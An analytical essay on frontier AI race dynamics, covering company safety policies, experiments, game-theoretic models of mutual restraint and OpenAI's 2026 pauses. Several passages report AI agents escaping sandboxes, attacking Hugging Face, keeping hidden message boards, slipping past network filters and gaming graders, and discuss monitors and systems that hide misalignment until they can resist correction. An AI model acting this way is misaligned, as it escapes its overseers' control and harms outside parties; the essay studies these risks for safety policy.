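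Ding's examples show how hard this is to observe. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity programme shortly afterwards. We can't tell from public records whether the disclosure caused the expansion. The evidence from mathematics is clearer. OpenAI says it started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

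### What companies promise if a rival is careless

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy on catastrophic risk, and the statements about competitors in these policies show how much the companies expect the race to affect their own standards.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect in May 2025, the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable.

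Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was still the version listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. It separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

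An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
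- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a rival that is both close and careless, even though a developer feels the most pressure to launch when facing one. For other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". This gap may already matter, because the company links "highly capable" to the threshold for faster AI research that it declared met in November.

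Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and finished after stronger models had appeared. Governments had moved slowly. The strictest protections might also be impossible for one company, since RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic adds in the new policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive said in an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

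Critics objected that Anthropic had changed the nature of its promise to stop. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that the old policy read as unconditional and that employees had never described it as depending on other companies. The commenter added that Anthropic could have said the policy was conditional if it had meant that, and called the change "of course massive". This is a strong objection, because a promise to stop is most valuable when a company has a lot to lose by stopping. Anthropic's best defence is that it changed the policy openly, before reaching the higher levels, instead of defining those levels so that they were easy to meet.

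Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss promises, but we can use their model to test Anthropic's claim about pausing alone. If one of the two uninformed teams that settle at 50% safety promises complete safety whatever happens, and its rival believes it, the rival no longer has to cut safety as much to win. The rival's best choice is then about 82% safety, which gives it a two-thirds chance of winning and lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 12%. The team that made the promise also gains, since its own chance of winning without a disaster rises from one in four to one in three.

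Suppose instead that the rival stays at 20% safety regardless. The promise then raises the chance of disaster from about 74% to 78%, because the careless rival wins almost every time. Anthropic's argument therefore works only if competitors wouldn't respond to its restraint, and even then restraint does little harm in this example. The model leaves out that a company that falls behind in a real race might lose the money and staff it needs for safety research.

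OpenAI does the opposite by default and keeps its requirements unless a competitor changes the situation. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the adjustment clause at the time. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so the latest version is worth checking before relying on the clause.

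OpenAI's test works better for misuse than for misalignment. If a rival already offers a system that helps people make weapons, a second one may add little danger, because an attacker needs only one. But each misaligned system can cause a catastrophe on its own, so a rival's reckless launch doesn't make a developer's own launch any safer. If two launches each have a q of 10% and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 19%.

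Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It has since revised the framework. Semafor reports that DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

All three positions require a company to know what its competitors are doing, and Anthropic asks for "strong evidence" before it commits to matching them. Such evidence is hard to get in a secretive race. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies that face a high risk of disaster would stop if their rivals did, but when they can't monitor each other well, the race turns into a war of attrition.

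A company can also do more than it has promised. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei, who has long hoped for a "race to the top" on safety, announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause is better evidence of restraint than a policy document, though it doesn't by itself limit what a company does with its models internally.

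### How people and AI models behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants compete in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a participant one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. But unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback for participants who won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

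The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. When they looked for other patterns among the 338 participants, they found people were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also made unsafe choices more likely, while being ahead made people more careful.

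These patterns need confirming, because the researchers looked for them after their main predictions failed. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would gamble with everyone's lives. Still, the results are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which weak teams take more risks. They also give some reason to think that rivals respond to restraint, since participants were more likely to switch to safe development when their opponent had just played safe.

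*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts AI models in similar dilemmas. It used GPT-5.1 to turn the multi-party risks in a public database of about 1,600 AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each structured as one of six standard games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race between them. Other scenarios are stag hunts, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to do the same.

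Fifteen models played each game against copies of themselves. They reached the best joint outcome in 61% of cases overall, 47% of prisoner's dilemmas, 57% of stag hunts and 77% of games of chicken, where a clash is the worst outcome for both sides. Results varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose restraint 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59%, DeepSeek V3.2 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative.

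The wording also affected the models' choices. When the researchers added explicit numbers for each outcome to the prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken, the models made the best joint choice about 11 percentage points less often on average. When the researchers removed the story and left only the numbers, the models chose the self-interested option in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

Cobben and colleagues also tried several remedies, of which the most effective was a trusted mediator who advised both sides. It raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. Messages and binding agreements helped on average, but in games of chicken they raised the rate of clashes from 6% to 26% and 38%, respectively. Models often pressed ahead when they learned that the other side would give way.

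GT-HarmBench is weak evidence of what a board or a president would do. The models it tested had no investors, careers or history with their rivals, and their answers partly reflect how each company trained them. The scenarios came from a model rather than from real decisions, though two annotators checked that a sample of 30 represented the intended games. The tested models are also older than today's best.

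The results matter more if decision-makers ask AI models for advice. A minister who consulted one of these models about an arms race could have received opposite recommendations depending on which company made it. A board may also get a more self-interested answer if it gives a model only the probabilities and scores for a launch than if it describes who would be harmed. The board should ask several models, with and without the numbers, and examine the advice more closely if the answers disagree.

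## Making a launch safer while rivals keep racing

A developer that can't persuade its rivals to slow down can still lower its own q. Every way of doing this takes time, computing power or some of the benefit of using the system, so the developer needs to know how much of its lead each measure would use up. It also needs to know how it would notice if a measure failed.

### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead of its rival can use its lead for safety work. If it is six months ahead, it can pause for four months and still launch first, provided the rival doesn't speed up.

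A developer with a lead over its rivals should decide how many months of that lead to spend on safety well before the system is ready. Once it is ready, customers are waiting, and there is always a reasonable case for using the time on a better product or a larger training run instead. A written plan can state how many months the developer has reserved, what safety work they are for, and who can release them for anything else. The plan should start from the low end of the estimated lead. If the lead is probably six months but could be two, the developer can commit two months now and decide on the rest when it has new evidence about the rival.

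Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the record mixed, saying that Anthropic has made some good decisions that required sacrifice and failed to make others. If a company published the number of months it had reserved, outsiders could check whether it used them.

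The delay also has to be long enough to be useful. In his September essay, Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A single developer is unlikely to have a lead that long. On 30 November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, for its next frontier model, according to Xinzhiyuan's *On ChatGPT's Fourth Anniversary, Altman Brakes Hard on Superintelligence* (2026), a report in Chinese. The postponement was for at least six weeks, a minimum well short of the year or two Amodei discusses.

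A government may be able to delay a launch for longer than any of its companies could alone. Suppose two American companies are a month apart and the nearest foreign developer is four months behind the leader. If the leading company pauses alone, its domestic rival overtakes it after a month, but if the government holds both companies back, they can pause for four months before the foreign developer catches up.

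### Protecting the lead from theft

A developer can lose its lead overnight if a rival steals its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. The rival then has the finished system without having to train it, and the developer may keep planning around a lead it no longer has.

In the earlier month-by-month example, launching now was worth 80 and the rival's launch was worth 56. Suppose four months of safety work would raise the value of the developer's launch to 84. If the rival has a 5% chance each month of stealing the model, and would launch it at once, the chance of theft during the pause is about 19%. Waiting is then worth about 79, so the developer should launch now. If better security cuts the monthly chance to 1%, waiting is worth about 83 and the pause is worthwhile. A developer should therefore improve its security before it starts a long pause.

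Tighter security slows developers down, because staff lose access to things they used to reach easily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stronger isolation of its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI designed those controls mainly to keep its models in, but restricting what can leave a network also makes theft harder. The controls may not stop a major state, since RAND considers security against the most capable attackers impossible for now. A developer that expects such an attacker should assume its usable lead is shorter than its lead on benchmarks. Its government can help by sharing intelligence about planned thefts.

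### Launching in stages

In a staged launch, the developer gives a system more freedom in steps and reviews the evidence before each one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes OpenAI's reviews as a model moves from research to internal use to public release. During research, teams of the company's own models try to break out of the sandboxes. Before employees can use a model, testers also check whether the monitors catch unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems. Before a public release, OpenAI examines the alerts from internal use, and outsiders test its most capable models. OpenAI says it has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

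An AGI should face its strictest review before employees get access, since internal use may be the launch that matters. Company rules have focused more on public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies to models released outside the company but to internal ones only "in some cases". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is stricter about the most dangerous systems. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

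Each stage also needs fixed stopping conditions. A good condition specifies an observable event, the response and the deadline for it. In August, OpenAI adopted one for its monitoring system (Fortune, 2026). If the teams on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they have to pause the training run or test. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A promise to stop if something "seriously concerning" happens is much weaker, because a team behind schedule can always argue that the latest problem isn't serious enough.

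Someone must also have the authority to enforce the condition. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, but the company's leaders could reject its advice. A board committee oversaw those leaders, who are also under the most pressure from competitors. A company could instead require a recorded board vote before anyone overrules a decision to stop.

### Limiting tasks, access and speed

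A developer can reduce the harm an AGI could do by limiting its tasks and access. For example, the developer might let it search for flaws in software but not help train its successor, or let it read the company's records but not change them. The developer can also run fewer copies of the AGI, or run them more slowly.

The speed at which AI agents work matters because people have to keep up with them. The agents that METR (2026) investigated after the Hugging Face attack sent about 14,000 messages and files a day. Looking at them all would take 29 reviewers, each reading one a minute for eight hours a day. Developers use other AI systems to do most of this reading, so people have to depend on those systems too.

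A developer usually loses less of its lead by restricting its AI than by pausing. Suppose unrestricted AI doubles the pace of a rival's research, while a cautious developer's restricted AI raises its own pace by only half. If the developer is three months ahead, the rival needs a year to catch up, compared with three months if the developer stopped altogether.

Limits usually fail through exceptions. Employees ask for a little more access to finish a task, and each request looks harmless. Developers also remove limits on purpose to find out what a model can do. The newsletter Transformer notes that OpenAI deliberately disabled the safeguards against hacking in the models that attacked Hugging Face, and that AI companies run models without guardrails internally. Testers have a good reason to remove safeguards, but a system with fewer safeguards needs tighter limits on what it can reach.

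### Using AI to speed up alignment research

AI can help researchers remove more risk during a short lead by doing some of the safety work. If researchers alone removed 5% of the remaining risk each month, q would fall from 20% to about 18% in two months. If AI helped them remove 20% a month, q would fall to about 13% in the same time.

In July 2023, OpenAI set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, as its main plan for aligning superintelligence. It promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, the project's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved their team. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI still wants to use AI to make AI safer, and expects AI models to do most of its security work before long, including defending against other models.

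One objection is that this research would come from systems whose own alignment is in doubt. A misaligned system might hide a flaw in a safety method or recommend a successor that shared its goals. Even without intending to deceive, a system that has learned to satisfy graders, as the July agents apparently had, could produce safety results that please reviewers but are wrong. These errors would be most likely when the system was misaligned, which is when the developer most needs the research to be right.

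One reply is to give AI tasks whose results people can check, such as finding a way past a monitor or repeating an experiment. Another is to have weaker models, which people have used for longer and understand better, supervise stronger ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, tested this by training GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2. On language tasks, with the best method, the resulting model performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It therefore outperformed its supervisor but lost some of GPT-4's ability. The model also wasn't trying to mislead its supervisor, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that are.

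These replies hold for much of the routine work in alignment research, but not for judging whether a new system's goals are right, because nobody has an answer to check against. A board should lower its estimate of q only for AI-assisted results that people have been able to check, and should ask how many results meet that condition.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI has tried several of these measures under pressure. On 20 July it discovered that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut them down. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the first pause in training to late July, although OpenAI did not announce it until 18 August.

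OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which it confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other work continued, and the suspended tasks resumed one by one as they met new security requirements, starting with safety and alignment research. When OpenAI announced the pause, many tasks involving Astra were still suspended, as was its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

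OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but then extended it to all reinforcement learning and all tests in which sufficiently capable models used tools. It also separated risky work more strictly from the internet, so that a single breach would not be enough for a model to get out.

This did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent doing a search exercise was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case for the run had taken it for granted that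 the agent was cut off from the live web, and that monitors would notice if it ever got through.

OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and testers had attacked the system again. Work restarted on 1 October after 11 days, with training cut off from the live internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. By November OpenAI also had a central system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The output of frontier research models also stops if that system becomes unavailable, so its failure should no longer leave them running.

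Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also complained that it increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow the same standards. OpenAI was arguing for shared rules, so it had a reason to emphasise how acting alone had hurt its competitive position.

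The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, a little over a quarter of a three-month lead. The actual loss could be smaller, because other work continued, or larger, because some projects stayed suspended for longer. OpenAI still had a very fast year by its own main measure of progress, how well its models predict text. Xinzhiyuan reports that this measure improved more in less than a year than in almost four years before that. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much more it would have improved without the pauses.

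OpenAI's pause is weak evidence of how much a company loses by holding back voluntarily, because it followed breaches that the company had to repair. Continuing might have hurt OpenAI more. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. Pausing is harder to justify to investors when nothing has visibly gone wrong, and GPT-6.1 Astra's delay is closer to that situation.

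### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

A developer that is behind can also make the leader's launch safer by leaving the race. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

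Such a promise can make sense even for a developer that wants to win. Suppose two developers each have an even chance of winning, and the winner's q is 20% if they race. If one instead helps the other win, the other can take its time and cut q to 5%. For a helper that scores its own aligned AGI at 100, helping is better than racing only if it scores the rival's aligned AGI above about 73.

OpenAI's promise to stand aside and help a safe rival that gets close to AGI first has several weaknesses. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough to qualify, and developers tend to believe they are more careful than their rivals. The promise also doesn't apply when OpenAI and a rival are level, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI's investors would lose a lot of money if it stood aside, and competition regulators might object to two leading developers joining forces.

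The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, but the company has never publicly invoked the clause. OpenAI now publicly praises commercial competition. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, Altman and his colleagues say competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The limits they propose would apply to every laboratory and leave all of them competing. Unless OpenAI restates the promise with a clear trigger and an independent judge, other developers shouldn't plan on its help.

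### Whether failures will show in time

All these measures except the Charter's promise help only if a failure shows before it becomes irreversible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerously misaligned, and that the research and employee stages each expose half of the misaligned systems that reach them. The chance that a misaligned system reaches the public is then 2.5%. But if a failure at the employee stage can't be undone, only the research stage helps, and the risk is 5%. If the system behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction, neither stage exposes it and the risk is still 10%.

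Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Amodei. He thinks Amodei's strategy depends on careful operation and moderate caution being enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but regards the standard Anthropic sets for the industry as "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

Defenders of launching in stages can answer that failures have so far appeared early. The escapes in July and September happened during research and did little damage. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for taking a misaligned internal model offline until it had built new safeguards. But nobody knows how many failures went unnoticed. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce AI found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

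AI systems probably won't go from clumsy to perfect deception in one step. Weaker versions will probably try to misbehave and get caught, which would warn developers about their successors. That warning depends on gradual progress. If research speeds up, a model may improve so much between two reviews that the developer never sees the clumsy version. Developers could partly solve this by reviewing models after a set gain in capability instead of every few months.

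Early signs also help only if someone acts on them. The agents' unauthorised message boards dated back to May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had watched for such channels and stopped when it found one, it might have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be robust and independent of one another.

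A staged launch therefore protects much better against failures that show up early than against a misaligned system that behaves well until the later stages. A board should estimate the two risks separately, and a good record in the early stages should mainly lower its estimate of the first. Limits on access are more useful against the second, because they restrict what a system can do even if nobody has noticed that it is misaligned.

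| Measure | Cost in lead time | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving part of the lead | The months reserved | The months go to products or larger training runs |
| Protecting the model from theft | Slower work for staff | A rival improves suddenly without the computing power to explain it |
| Launching in stages | The time each review takes | Reviews never delay a model |
| Limiting tasks, access and speed | Part of the speed-up from AI | Exceptions become routine |
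| Using AI for alignment research | Staff time to check results | q falls because of results nobody has checked |
| Pausing after an incident | 14 and 11 days in OpenAI's case | A similar breach happens again |
| Helping a safer rival | The helper's own chance of winning | No rival ever qualifies |

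## Working out whether mutual restraint is possible

A developer that makes its own launch safer can still lose to a rival that doesn't. The launch-or-wait calculation used a fixed chance, r, that the rival would launch during a delay. But the rival is making the same calculation about the developer, so each side's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. Researchers who have modelled this disagree about whether two rivals that both fear a catastrophe could stop racing.

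### Where a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

People who believe that rivals can't stop often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, disputes this with a small model. If neither side launches, both score 0. A side that launches an aligned AGI gains W, and the other loses W. If the AGI is misaligned, both lose D. When both sides race, each has an even chance of winning, so the gain and loss of W cancel out and only the risk of catastrophe remains.

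The table shows what each outcome is worth to one side if W is 10 and D is 90.

| Outcome | Value | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side launches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side launches alone | (1 − q)W − qD | 5 | −10 |
| Both sides race | −qD | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the rival launches | −(1 − q)W − qD | −14 | −26 |

If the rival is going to launch, racing is better than holding back at either level of risk, because the chance of catastrophe is the same and this side might win. Both sides also prefer mutual restraint to a race. So the type of game depends on whether launching alone is better than nobody launching, which is true when (1 − q)W > qD, or equivalently q < W/(W + D).

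Below that line, each side should launch regardless of what it expects the other to do, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each side prefers to hold back if the other will, so the situation is a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by abandoning it alone, but both sides racing is also an equilibrium.

The line is at 10% if D is nine times W, as in the table, and at 1% if D is 99 times W. The essay responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The line reaches 50% only if D equals W, meaning that a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. The essay also notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. If they think a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, they should prefer mutual restraint to launching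 alone.

Ash mainly argued that nuclear weapons are different because a country can build them without using them and can fire back if attacked. A side that holds back from AGI cannot retaliate. In the essay's model, the deterrent is instead the danger of a side's own launch, since a developer that launches alone runs a 20% risk of destroying itself along with everyone else.

Scoring restraint as 0 is a simplification. If holding back led to a safer launch later, worth half of W, the line would fall from 10% to 5%. One reader of the essay suggested that leaders who expect to die of old age without AGI may instead see restraint as a loss. If that loss were half of W, the line would rise to 15%.

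People in the same country can also be on different sides of the line. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, wrote in an essay for TIME that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care much more. Suppose the public thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a company's leaders value winning twice as much as the public does. The leaders' line is then about 18%. At a q of 15%, they would want to launch even if every rival had stopped, while the public would want them to hold back.

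### How sure each side has to be of the other

In a stag hunt, a developer has to judge how likely the rival is to hold back. Launching improves the developer's position by (1 − q)W whatever the rival does. It also brings a risk of catastrophe that costs qD, but only if the rival would have held back, because otherwise the world faces that risk anyway. Holding back is therefore the better choice when the probability that the rival will hold back is above:

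(1 − q)W / (qD)

If q is 20% and D is nine times W, this is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. The table gives the required confidence for other values.

| q | D is 9 times W | D is 20 times W | D is 99 times W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch regardless | 95% | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 45% | 9% |
| 20% | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 5% | 1% |

The rival needs the same confidence in the developer. Suppose each side will hold back only if it sees at least a 44% chance that the other will too. If both put that chance at 50%, both hold back, and each has reason to trust the other more next time. If both put it at 40%, both launch, even though they agree about every danger.

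The developer and its rival may also disagree about q. A rival that puts q at 5%, with D at nine times W, is in a prisoner's dilemma and will launch no matter how trustworthy the developer is. So the developer needs to know what the rival believes about the risk, as well as what the rival has promised.

Extra rivals make restraint harder. If a developer has four rivals that decide independently, and a launch by any of them would end the restraint, it needs to be about 82% sure that each one will hold back to be 44% sure that all four will. Rivals that respond to the same evidence would tend to hold back together, so the developer could be less sure of each one.

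### How the fear of losing raises the requirement

Ash and Aschenbrenner both emphasise how terrible it would be to come second. The LessWrong author replies that this can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, because which game it is depends on whether a developer prefers launching alone to nobody launching, and the developer doesn't come second in either case.

But the fear of losing does change how much trust the developer needs. With q at 20% and D at nine times W, the required confidence is 29% if losing does no harm, 44% if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 80% if losing is as bad as a catastrophe. Two governments that dread each other's victory could therefore both prefer mutual restraint but not trust each other enough to choose it.

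In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that even governments that care only about their own survival should find restraint attractive. They call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then argue that the same assumptions that are supposed to justify racing also make it extremely dangerous.

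To win a race to superintelligence, a country would have to avoid a war, a loss of control and a collapse of democracy. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A lead would probably become decisive only if AI improved very rapidly, which is also when AI would be hardest to control. The few people in charge of such a system would have as great an advantage over their own country as over its enemies.

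In Katzke and Futerman's example of the argument for racing, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and that any outcome of that would be as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and on these numbers it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too.

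The additional dangers lower that requirement. If war and the collapse of democracy each add a separate 10% risk, and the United States considers them equally bad, building has a 27% chance of leading to disaster. The United States then needs to be only 73% sure that China will show restraint, and it is already 80% sure. But the leaders deciding whether to build may not see concentrating power in their own hands as a disaster.

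Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still be enough. This depends on how each outcome is scored. In their general illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. If only one side builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, so each side needs to be only 11% sure that the other will hold back. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, but their text shows that they meant the reverse.) The difference between 11% and 90% comes mostly from how bad each side thinks losing would be.

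### Restraint as slower development

Restraint can also mean that both sides keep developing AGI but take more care. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, somebody always builds AGI, and each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

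Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%.

| Choices | Payoff to one country | c = 10 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | (A + B)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 30 |
| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 50 | 10 |
| Only its rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | −10 |

Accelerating increases a country's expected share of the prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 here. If this increase is more than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the race is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a stag hunt. In that case, holding back is worthwhile for a country only if it thinks the probability that the other will also hold back is at least the increase divided by c, or 40% when c is 50.

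If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 2,000, acceleration has to raise its probability by only one percentage point for c to reach 20. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments expect the same losses. If one government puts c at 50 and the other at 10, the second accelerates whatever the first does, and the first then does better by accelerating too.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each one. Until it arrives, the countries earn interim returns from their existing AI. If each country commits to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when:

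((1 − k)/k) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Here k is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, C is a country's interim return when both keep to the baseline, and F is its interim return when it accelerates alone. If c is 10 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, C has to exceed F by about 1.1. That may be unrealistic, since a company or country that moves faster usually earns more before AGI arrives.

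Mutual restraint is more likely if the countries can respond to each other. They could agree to keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both would accelerate for good. Suppose c is still 10, and each country gets 5 per round under mutual restraint, 7 if it accelerates alone and 4 if both accelerate. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, keeping to the agreement is worth 105 and breaking it is worth about 91. If the chance is 50%, keeping to it is worth 65 and breaking it is worth 65.5.

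The threat of retaliation works best while AGI is still far off. If progress is accelerating, as METR found, governments may have less time to rely on that threat than they think. They also can't retaliate against a rival for speeding up if they haven't detected it.

Another RAND analysis gives less reason for hope about repetition. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a preemptive strike. Root also finds, in agreement with the other RAND study, that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes risks to everyone that build up over time.

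Most of these models treat the rivals as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows one to be ahead. A race is most likely to be the only stable outcome when the two are close. When the gap is wider, the follower may still race if the leader pauses, because it may see the pause as its only chance to overtake. The leader therefore can't infer from its own caution that the follower will be cautious too. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can be confident that racing would succeed.

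### Launching at an expected loss

Tan starts with a race already under way, in which one side will launch and the other will follow. Let V be the value of an aligned AGI, s the loser's share of that value, and I the cost of launching. The expected payoff is (1 − s)(1 − q)V − qD − I for the side that launches first and s(1 − q)V − qD for the side that follows.

Since both figures include the same −qD, launching first is the better of the two once V exceeds:

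I / ((1 − 2s)(1 − q))

But a launch is worthwhile in itself, compared with nobody launching, only if V exceeds:

(I + qD) / ((1 − s)(1 − q))

If I is 1, s is 0, q is 20% and D is 100, these thresholds are 1.25 and 26.25. The "suicide region" lies between them, where actors launch at an expected loss. For example, if V is 10, launching is worth −13 and following is worth −20. Each side would rather launch than follow, though both would be better off if nobody launched.

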